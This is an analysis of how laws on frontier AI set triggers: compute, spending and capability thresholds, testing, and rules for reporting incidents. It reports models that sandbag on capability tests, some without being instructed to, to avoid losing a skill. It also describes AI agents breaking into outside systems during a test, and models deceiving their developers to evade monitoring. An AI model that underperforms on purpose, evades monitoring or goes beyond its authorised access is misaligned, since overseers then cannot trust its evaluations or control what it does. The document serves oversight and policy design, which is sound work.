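Most of a model's training compute used to go into pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation assumed that larger pretraining runs would remain the main source of progress. He cited reports that the latest large runs had disappointed their developers. He also pointed to the limited supply of text. One estimate put it at about 300 trillion tokens (pieces of words), and leading models were already using around 15 trillion.

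Researchers disagreed even then about whether pretraining had stalled. But even if it hasn't, compute tests become less reliable when developers have other ways to improve a model. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, became better at mathematics and programming by using more computing on each question before it answered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in these subjects. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

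*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main compute thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model uses while answering. It concludes that the thresholds are useful for initial screening but insufficient as a system of regulation.

Even training compute is harder to count than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include compute used to generate artificial training data, on a run that failed, or on an experiment that added nothing to the model. If a model keeps learning after release, the total might never be final. SB 53 settles part of this by including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which train an existing model further. It doesn't mention artificial data, so two careful companies could report different totals for the same work.

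### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies based on their characteristics. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. A regulator can sensibly judge medicines one at a time, they argue, because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

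The comparison is persuasive for dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Many small models working together might do what none could do alone. Supervising the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as new, because the law can require reports every few months instead of at each release.

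A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms build frontier models that the split would be obvious. They say less about dangerous models from companies that spend little. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds based on a developer's characteristics generally undesirable for this reason, and cite DeepSeek as a small company whose models proved influential.

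Four invented developers show how much the choice of test matters.

| Developer | EU presumption | California, basic duties | California, full duties | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company: 10²⁷ FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with rich investors: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion spending | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
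| Company some way behind the frontier: 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $50 million revenue, $100 million spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient newcomer: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $100 million revenue, $200 million spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The strongest argument against a revenue test is that a start-up with few sales could be training the most capable model in the world. California wouldn't require it to publish a safety framework until the year after its sales passed $500 million. A law that imposed the full duties on any company that passed either the compute test or the spending test would close this gap, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention such combinations as worth considering. But a newcomer that built a capable model with too little compute and money to pass either test would be covered only if a regulator could designate models based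 on their capabilities, as the European Commission can.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if the law covered any company whose model has dangerous abilities, a company could stay outside it by not looking for those abilities. A company that the law already covers has less reason to avoid looking, since it has to run the tests and report the results whatever they show.

### From a tolerable risk to a test

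In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and a capability threshold to determine whether a model needs more safeguards. A limit on risk helps regulators decide where to set that threshold. In principle, they would rather compare risk with the limit directly, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable.

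The method starts with how much risk society will tolerate. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. Regulators disagree much more about how often to tolerate disasters that kill 1,000 people. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times looser than Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels. California's SB 53 defines how severe a catastrophe has to be but sets no acceptable probability.

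A legislature might decide that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It would then need a risk model, which traces the path from the AI system to the harm. Koessler and colleagues describe a path with five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. If 20 groups without expertise try each year, and each has a 5% chance of getting through each stage without AI, the yearly probability that one succeeds is about 20 × 0.05⁵, or 6 in a million. If a model raised the chance at every stage to 10%, the yearly probability would rise to about 200 in a million. The model would have added about 194 in a million, nearly twice the limit of 100 in a million.

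The third step is to find the ability that would use up the tolerable risk. In this example, it is the ability to raise a novice's chance of success from 5% to about 8.8% at every stage. A model that helped with only one stage would have to raise the chance there to 85% to add as much risk, so testers need to examine the whole path. The threshold also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many groups try each year. If 200 did, it would fall to about 6%. A company can't know that number, but an intelligence agency might have some idea.

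The law then needs a test for that ability. The most direct test is a trial in which half the novices attempt harmless versions of the tasks with the model's help and half attempt them without it. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 5% from one of 8.8% would take about 700 people in each group. Few developers could do this for every new model, so they also use simpler tests, such as questions written by experts. These measure how well a model answers questions, but not how much a novice could achieve with it.

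The trigger also needs a safety margin, because the test is imperfect and the model may improve before anyone reacts. The legislature in the example might choose 7% instead of 8.8%. The right margin depends mainly on how fast models improve and how long the government takes to act.

Testers must also decide what to compare the model with. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A fixed baseline keeps gradual increases in danger from being missed. If companies instead compared each new model with their rivals' latest ones, every model might seem to add little danger while the total kept rising.

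All the inputs in the example are invented, and nobody has good figures for most of them. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk estimates should inform a capability threshold without determining it. They also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. The method is still better than choosing a threshold by instinct, because critics can see which assumption they disagree with and work out how much it matters.

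### What experts thought in 2024

Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and other institutions surveyed experts about these choices in September and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

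| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A company that passes a capability threshold without adequate safeguards should pause | 0.83 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out models for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
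| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These experts broadly supported the division of work that Koessler and colleagues had proposed a few months earlier. Jonas Schuett helped write both papers, so this support isn't fully independent. The experts disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute. Private-sector experts averaged −0.17 on using compute to pick out models for scrutiny, while the other experts averaged 0.79. Private-sector experts were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold.

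The difference between the sectors may rest on only 12 people from the private sector and 33 others, since the reported averages are all multiples of one-twelfth for the first group and one thirty-third for the second. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, so the results may overstate support for them.

### What companies did at their own thresholds

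Companies already use capability thresholds in "if-then commitments", promising that if a model reaches a certain ability, they will apply certain safeguards or stop until they can. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

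OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing dangers and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat and needs safeguards during development as well. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

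OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached Critical, its highest risk level. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule this out, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full abilities. The Critical level therefore changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

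Anthropic's experience shows how much a capability trigger depends on its wording. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, so it applied stronger safeguards. It later adopted two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet Anthropic, assessing its own product, judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, but the judgment depends on what counts as a novel weapon and how much help is too much.

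A company can also change its promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reasoning is partly persuasive, since a careful company that stops alone may fall behind. But it makes the commitment weaker when competitors are close. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets developers loosen their own frameworks. A threshold set in law would bind both the company and its competitors.

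### Leaving enough time to act

A trigger set exactly at the dangerous level comes too late if a government then needs a year to put its rules into practice. If a model's ability doubles at a steady rate, the right level is:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Time horizon, one measure of ability, is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR usually reports it at 50%. Suppose that serious danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that time horizons double every four months. With a six-month lead time, horizons double one and a half times before reaching that level, so the trigger should be 160/2^1.5, or about 57 hours. With a 24-month lead time, they double six times, so the trigger should be 2.5 hours.

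| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 hours | 95 hours | 119 hours |
| 6 months | 40 hours | 57 hours | 88 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 18 months | 2.5 hours | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| 24 months | 38 minutes | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |

All three doubling times have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months for METR's measure at an 80% success rate. With a 24-month lead time, moving from the slowest of these rates to the fastest lowers the trigger from 15 hours to 38 minutes. Small disagreements about the trend therefore matter a great deal for governments that act slowly.

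The formula also gives governments a strong reason to shorten the lead time. If the doubling time is four months, a three-month delay, as for California's SB 53, allows a trigger at 95 hours, while an eighteen-month delay, as for the Illinois audits, requires a trigger at 7 hours. A government that has already hired its experts and passed its law can therefore leave companies alone for longer.

Current tests can't support the higher triggers. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could say with confidence whether a model had passed 57 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to create because someone has to measure how long a skilled person takes to finish them. A legislature could set the trigger at 16 hours, which METR can still measure, but METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. If the doubling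 time is four months, going from 16 hours to 160 takes about 13 months, so rules that took longer than that to put in place would come too late even with the lower trigger.

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly, but a regulator learns a model's ability only when somebody tests it. If a company tests its models every six months, a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, so the lead time should include that gap. Time horizon is also an average over particular kinds of tasks, most of them in software. A model could be dangerous in biology with a much shorter horizon, or reach 160 hours in programming without knowing how to make a weapon. The 160-hour figure is only an example, and a real law would need a risk model to justify its number.

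### Tests that miss danger and tests that invent it

Measurement errors also reduce lead time. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts a trigger by about five weeks. A test that measured only half of a model's true time horizon would delay the trigger by four months.

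A test can understate a model's ability if the testers give it poor instructions, too little time or no access to useful software. A company has a reason to accept a low score if a high one would bring new duties. Only seven of the twelve company policies include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

The model itself may also underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, fail questions about dangerous subjects while still answering ordinary ones well. Later that year Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents warning that developers would remove the skill from any model that scored above 50%. Some models then gave more wrong answers without being asked to. A legal capability threshold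 would create a similar situation, since a model could learn about the law from its training data.

Testers can look for sandbagging by training a copy of the model to do its best on similar tasks, or by examining its internal workings. Odd scores are another clue, such as a new model doing worse than its predecessor only in biology. None of these methods is certain to work against a model that is good at hiding what it can do, so a careful legislature would keep some duties, such as protecting the model from theft, independent of test results.

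Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Requiring a second, independent test of equal quality to confirm each alarm would reduce the false alarms to about 2, but it would also raise the number of dangerous models missed from 1 to about 2.

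How cautious a trigger should be depends on what it requires of a company. A false alarm does little harm if the company only has to run further tests, but much more if it has to withdraw a useful product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a threshold has caught by mistake. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, though companies would also lobby for exemptions they didn't deserve.

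### Who should run the tests

Developers know their models best and can test them at any time, including during training, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. In the 2024 survey, experts preferred to have accredited outside organisations decide whether a model had passed a threshold. This option had an average score of 1.28, compared with 0.89 for state bodies and 0.79 for developers.

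Most outside testers currently depend on developers' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers take part voluntarily and have considerable influence over the terms. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. Developers also sometimes change a system after outside testing ends, so the public uses a version that no independent tester has examined.

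Outside testers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety at the start of 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A law that required outside tests of every frontier model next month would probably lead to hurried tests.

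A government institute doesn't depend on fees from companies, and it can use classified information about weapons and attackers. But it needs a legal right of access to models, which neither the British nor the American institute has. The European Commission has that right and can use it even before a model's release, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission still has to find people who can inspect them.

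The most practical arrangement is probably for developers to run the routine tests and for outsiders to repeat the ones that decide whether a threshold has been passed. The law would have to guarantee the outsiders access to the model without its safeguards, since a test of the public version mostly measures how well the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to fund testing so that developers don't choose and pay their own testers, including an industry levy and a fund run by the regulator. They don't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence yet on which works best.

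## Writing a trigger based on incidents

Under an incident trigger, a legal duty or power takes effect after a harmful event or a near miss. The trigger depends on what a model has done, whereas a test before release shows what a model can do under the tester's conditions. A legislature writing such a trigger has to decide which events count, how severe they must be, how strong the evidence must be that AI caused them, who reports them and how soon, and which official confirms the report.

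Most existing law only requires developers to report incidents. The wording of that duty still matters for any stronger trigger, because officials can't respond to an incident if nobody has to tell them about it.

### Which events count

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act bill list much the same four kinds of "critical safety incident": someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a catastrophic risk materialises, a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

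The laws differ on whether an incident must cause harm before it counts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that deception is the only one of California's four incident types that counts without confirmed harm. New York's list has similar conditions, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The FRONTIER Act drops the harm requirement for theft and loss of control. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

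| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no harm yet | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Generally doesn't count | Counts |
| Loss of control, no harm yet | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Generally doesn't count | Counts |
| Deceiving the developer, no harm yet | Counts if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | As in California | Generally doesn't count | As in California |
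| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | None in Article 55 | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

Harm from a catastrophic risk counts under all three American texts. They share California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The federal bill's definition is slightly wider than California's because it includes help with cyber weapons, and the help needn't be expert-level as long as it isn't publicly available. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

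Those figures are a reasonable guide to which dangers companies should plan for, but they make a poor trigger. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both thresholds. The phrase "a single incident" creates another gap. If the same fault in a model injured three people at each of 30 hospitals, a company could argue that it had caused 30 small incidents instead of one with 90 victims.

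The European wording has the opposite weakness. It has no numbers, so a developer has to guess when harm to health becomes "serious" and can't easily tell from its own data whether someone has breached a law on fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in finance. DORA uses several measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or losses above €100,000. It also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause.

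### Who knows what happened

The American texts require that a model "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, while the European definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. None of them specifies how sure the reporter must be of AI's role. This omission matters most for incidents involving weapons. Gomez and colleagues examined an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, but excluded it under their framework because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A law that required proof of AI's role at the outset would also exclude a real attack until investigators had seen the attacker's chat records.

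The developer has the chat records, so it can see that its model explained how to make a toxin, but it usually can't see what the user did next. A hospital that treats the poisoned patients doesn't know about the chat. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and argue that it justifies mandatory reporting, because the company that sees the early signs has the least incentive to report them.

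A law also shouldn't depend on developers alone to report incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. New York's law and the federal FRONTIER Act both let the public submit reports, though the federal bill requires the Under Secretary to review reports only if they come from developers.

A trigger could reasonably require stronger proof for more serious consequences. Suspicion should be enough for a report, because a mistaken report does little harm. An order that lasts for months should require a finding by someone who has examined the evidence.

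The FRONTIER Act leaves this last step incomplete. The Under Secretary must review each developer's report but doesn't have to decide whether the event was a critical safety incident. The bill's emergency orders depend on a separate finding by the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a licensed auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill doesn't require a similar referral for incident reports, so a report could be filed without leading to any action.

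### When the clock starts

The federal bill has two versions with different reporting deadlines, which are easy to confuse. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill introduced in July, which LegiScan lists as H.R. 9925, shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. It keeps the 24-hour deadline but requires developers to send that report to a law enforcement agency.

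When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days run from discovery, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal site Counsel Stack. New York's 72 hours run from the developer's "determination" that an incident occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start once the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief".

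Suppose that on 5 March engineers have strong evidence of a break-in, and on 2 April the company's lawyers formally conclude that it was a critical safety incident. The federal bill would require a report by 8 March and New York by 5 April. California allows fifteen days to New York's three, but its deadline would still come first, on 20 March, if the engineers' evidence counts as discovery. If the lawyers' conclusion counts instead, California's deadline would be 17 April.

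A Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers would apply even earlier, when an incident is only suspected. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that large AI contractors would have to disclose "known or suspected" security incidents with each bid and at least every 90 days. A 72-hour deadline would apply only to acute national security risks.

The incidents of 2026 show how long the delays can be without such rules. An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics site on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins at least three months after the first one. The Hugging Face attack became public within three days of ending, because the victim noticed it.

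A short reporting deadline might not have shortened these delays much, because it only limits how long a company takes to report an incident after noticing it. A company that takes eleven weeks to notice an incident and reports it three days later has complied with every text in the table. To shorten the time companies take to notice, a law has to require them to keep records of what their agents do and to review those records.

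Faster reporting would not have told the public more, either. Canary Institute's post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* notes that the June draft would have required OpenAI only to give the government a confidential report on the Hugging Face attack. The company's voluntary statement told the public more than the draft would have.

### Why near misses have to count

A trigger that requires harm takes effect only after the harm has occurred, so it cannot prevent a frontier model's first serious failure, which might be irreversible.

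Counting near misses makes it more likely that a law will take effect before a catastrophe. Suppose, for example, a dangerous kind of failure happens repeatedly, and each time there is a 1% chance that it becomes a catastrophe and a 99% chance that someone stops it. If the law takes effect after three near misses, the probability that a catastrophe comes first is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If it takes effect after ten, the probability is nearly 10%. If the trigger counts only catastrophes, one must happen before the law takes effect.

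This assumes that companies report every near miss. If they report only one in five, the government gets its warnings later under the same legal threshold, and the probability that a catastrophe comes before the third report rises from 3% to about 14%.

Other fields already treat near misses as evidence. Gomez and colleagues cite aviation rules that require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. They also cite the international health regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. In April 2026, they found no binding AI rule with a general requirement to report near misses. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill this gap because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of its four kinds of incident don't require any harm to have occurred.

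A near-miss rule can also be too broad. Frontier developers catch many small failures every day, and an agency with a few dozen experts couldn't review a report of every refused request and blocked command. A better rule would require a report when a model gets past a safeguard, or when only luck or an outsider stopped it. Developers should also have to report any theft of a model's weights, because they can't undo it and won't know how the thief uses the model.

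### Why punishment reduces reporting

A company that finds a hidden near miss can weigh the cost of reporting it against the expected cost of concealment. If it cares only about money, it will report when

*R* < *d* × *F*

where *R* is the cost of reporting, *d* is the probability that someone discovers the concealment, and *F* is the resulting fine. With a 10% chance of discovery, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation creates an expected cost of $100,000. Almost any bad publicity would cost a frontier developer more. Under the FRONTIER Act each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of concealment could bring fines of $365 million, and the expected cost would be $36.5 million.

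Even that might be too little if a report automatically stopped a company's work. The two-week halt in the earlier example would waste about $700 million of computing. A company that hid an incident and was certain to be caught after a year would pay only about half that in fines. Reputation and conscience also influence companies, and a whistleblower can make discovery much more likely. But if reporting an incident triggers the heaviest consequence, companies have a strong reason not to report.

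One remedy is to keep incident reports from being used to penalize the companies that file them. H.R. 9363, a House bill on voluntary reporting, would bar the government from using what companies share to regulate them. The Canary Institute post compares this to aviation, where airlines and their staff can report near misses without giving officials evidence against them. The post also notes that the bill's protections, as drafted, would expire after five years, which on a plain reading would expose every report already filed.

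Another remedy is to give the investigation to a body that can't punish anyone. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, a November 2026 bill to create a national board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Nobody would face liability based on its findings. But the board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, so political disagreement could prevent one.

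If the law barred courts from using anything in an incident report, a reckless company could report quickly and avoid paying for the damage it caused. The law should therefore protect the report itself but leave investigators free to use logs and witnesses. A late or false report should get no protection.

Confidentiality can also limit what people learn from incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public-records law but lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to send Congress anonymised totals every year, starting by January 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which company an account described, so officials may remove the details that would make it useful.

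### What an unsettled definition does to a law

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies that run vital services to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. But Congress left a federal agency to define which incidents and companies the law covers, and the duty to report begins only when the agency's final rule takes effect. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in a critique of OpenAI's proposals that there was still no settled definition. The 72-hour deadline was therefore still unenforceable four years after the law passed.

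According to the commentary, the same danger exists in AI legislation, where loss of control, for example, has no agreed method of measurement. The FRONTIER Act makes loss of control a reportable incident without defining it. The agent that opened private Medicare files had set out to collect public health data. A company could plausibly call this a mistake in carrying out a task, while a prosecutor could just as plausibly call it loss of control.

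Other proposals leave more to later rules. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models it covers. New York put its definition in the statute, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the state's new office can also make rules. That office may accept federal law as an alternative reporting standard, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

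An agency needs room to revise a definition as models change. To provide it without repeating the mistake of 2022, a legislature can write a usable definition into the law, apply it from a fixed date, and let the agency amend it later. If the agency is late, the original definition stays in force. A short list of required facts also helps companies report an incident before they fully understand it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York requires companies to report the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model.

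### Deciding when incidents add up

Twenty reports of the same fault may indicate an emergency, even though a single report may mean little. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell the difference.

Gomez and colleagues assess each incident against eight criteria. They first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the event falls within the scheme's scope. Incidents involving stolen weights, loss of control or help with a weapon of mass destruction then escalate immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. For other incidents, they check whether the cause is shared with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it spreads across borders, and whether permanent damage in one country affects another. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness other systems may share. An incident normally escalates if its severity reaches 4 on a five-level scale and it spreads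 across borders.

In a test of this approach on ten documented incidents, five escalated, two produced an alert and three dropped out. One alert concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database holding 1.5 million authentication tokens.

The exercise is useful for finding gaps but doesn't show how accurate the criteria are, since the same team designed them, applied them and judged the results. The paper is also inconsistent in reporting that sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots were escalated because of their combined severity, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The assessors apparently used their own judgment where the scale fell short. A national law could borrow the list for immediate escalation but would have little use for the cross-border criteria, which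 are meant to identify incidents that need an international response.

Even combined totals can mislead. If use of AI agents triples and reported incidents double, the number of incidents per use has fallen by a third. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt methods that health agencies use when case counts are incomplete. They sort each type of harm into one of six phases:

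1. Nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Incidents are rare.
3. Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Incidents are common and uncontrolled.
5. Incidents are common, but controls limit them.
6. Incidents are rare and controls work.

Abraham and colleagues tried the method on 75 self-driving car incidents between 2014 and 2025, and on deepfake fraud. For the cars, they could check news-based records against the collision reports and mileage that California requires companies to submit. On average, reports appeared 170 days after the event, so a trigger based on last quarter's total would miss many of that quarter's incidents. They concluded that statistical models alone couldn't classify the phases reliably, and that a panel of experts should decide with the models' help. Their deepfake case was weaker because they had to estimate use from the popularity of software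 projects. Frontier developers know how much people use their models, so a law could require usage figures along with incident reports.

A panel can still take too long if a danger spreads between companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a two-layer system for models that developers use internally. In one layer, testers and companies report dangers to a government office, which passes them to specialist groups with responses agreed in advance. In the other, the strictness of a company's safeguards depends on a model's potential reach, how much independent testing it has had, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

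The reach measure multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and by the share of users and systems it could affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with half the autonomy and a fifth of the reach of the leading systems would score a tenth of its compute. The testing measure gives an hour of testing with full access five times the weight of an hour through the public interface alone. Mehta calls these weights placeholders and outlines exercises that could test the system, but reports no trial of it.

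The July attack shows a weakness in the reach measure. OpenAI believed that its agents couldn't reach the internet, so the agents would have scored low until they reached it. Mehta proposes a minimum score for capable models in closed environments, and the attack suggests that the minimum should be high.

### A sample clause

The following clause puts these choices together. Its figures are only illustrations.

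1. A developer must report to the regulator if one of its frontier models enters a computer system without authorisation, keeps acting after the developer tries to stop it, deceives the developer to avoid monitoring, or gives help with a weapon of mass destruction that isn't publicly available. This applies whether or not the event causes harm. It doesn't apply to a test designed to produce the behavior.
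2. A developer must also report any theft of a frontier model's weights.
3. The report is due within 72 hours after any employee or contractor has reasonable grounds to suspect the event. The developer may correct it later.
4. Within 14 days, the regulator must publish a decision on whether the event occurred and whether it was severe. It is severe if the model materially contributed to more than ten deaths or serious injuries or to $100 million in damage, or probably would have done so if nobody had stopped it. The regulator must count together events within one year that share a cause.
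5. Nobody may use a prompt and truthful report as evidence for a fine against whoever made it. Evidence from other sources remains usable.

A company could evade this clause by making sure nobody suspects anything. It might keep few records of what its agents do on outside systems, delete them after a week, or leave the review to software that never alerts an employee. The 72-hour deadline would then never start. The legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to keep such records for a year and review them every month. The deadline would run from the day a competent review would have revealed the event. Longer storage would cost money and create some risk to users' privacy, so the duty should cover the agents' actions and not every conversation.

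Developers could also exploit the words "authorisation" and "test" to avoid the trigger. A developer could tell its agents that they may use any system they can reach, and then claim that it had authorised every break-in. Or it could describe a whole training run as a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their capabilities, so a lawyer could base this argument on the facts of that incident. The clause should require authorisation from the system's owner, and the exception for tests should end as soon as a model affects a person or a system outside the test. A security company could still let an agent attack a client's network with the client's permission.

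## Deciding what the trigger sets in motion

The sample incident clause ends with a regulator's published decision that an event was severe. That decision has no effect unless the legislature has attached a consequence to it. The legislature has to decide when a duty starts and lapses, what an official may order, and whether the official has discretion.

### When duties begin and end

Most sunrise clauses use a calendar date, which gives companies and officials a known period to prepare. The FRONTIER Act (text on LegiScan) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Large developers would have to publish a framework and follow it within a year of enactment. The bill itself lists what a framework must contain, so this duty would start on time and be enforceable even if the standards were late. By contrast,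 a slow agency left the duty in the 2022 law on cyber incidents unenforceable.

The bill is less flexible about whom it covers. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, but could only raise them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary companies begin to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to them.

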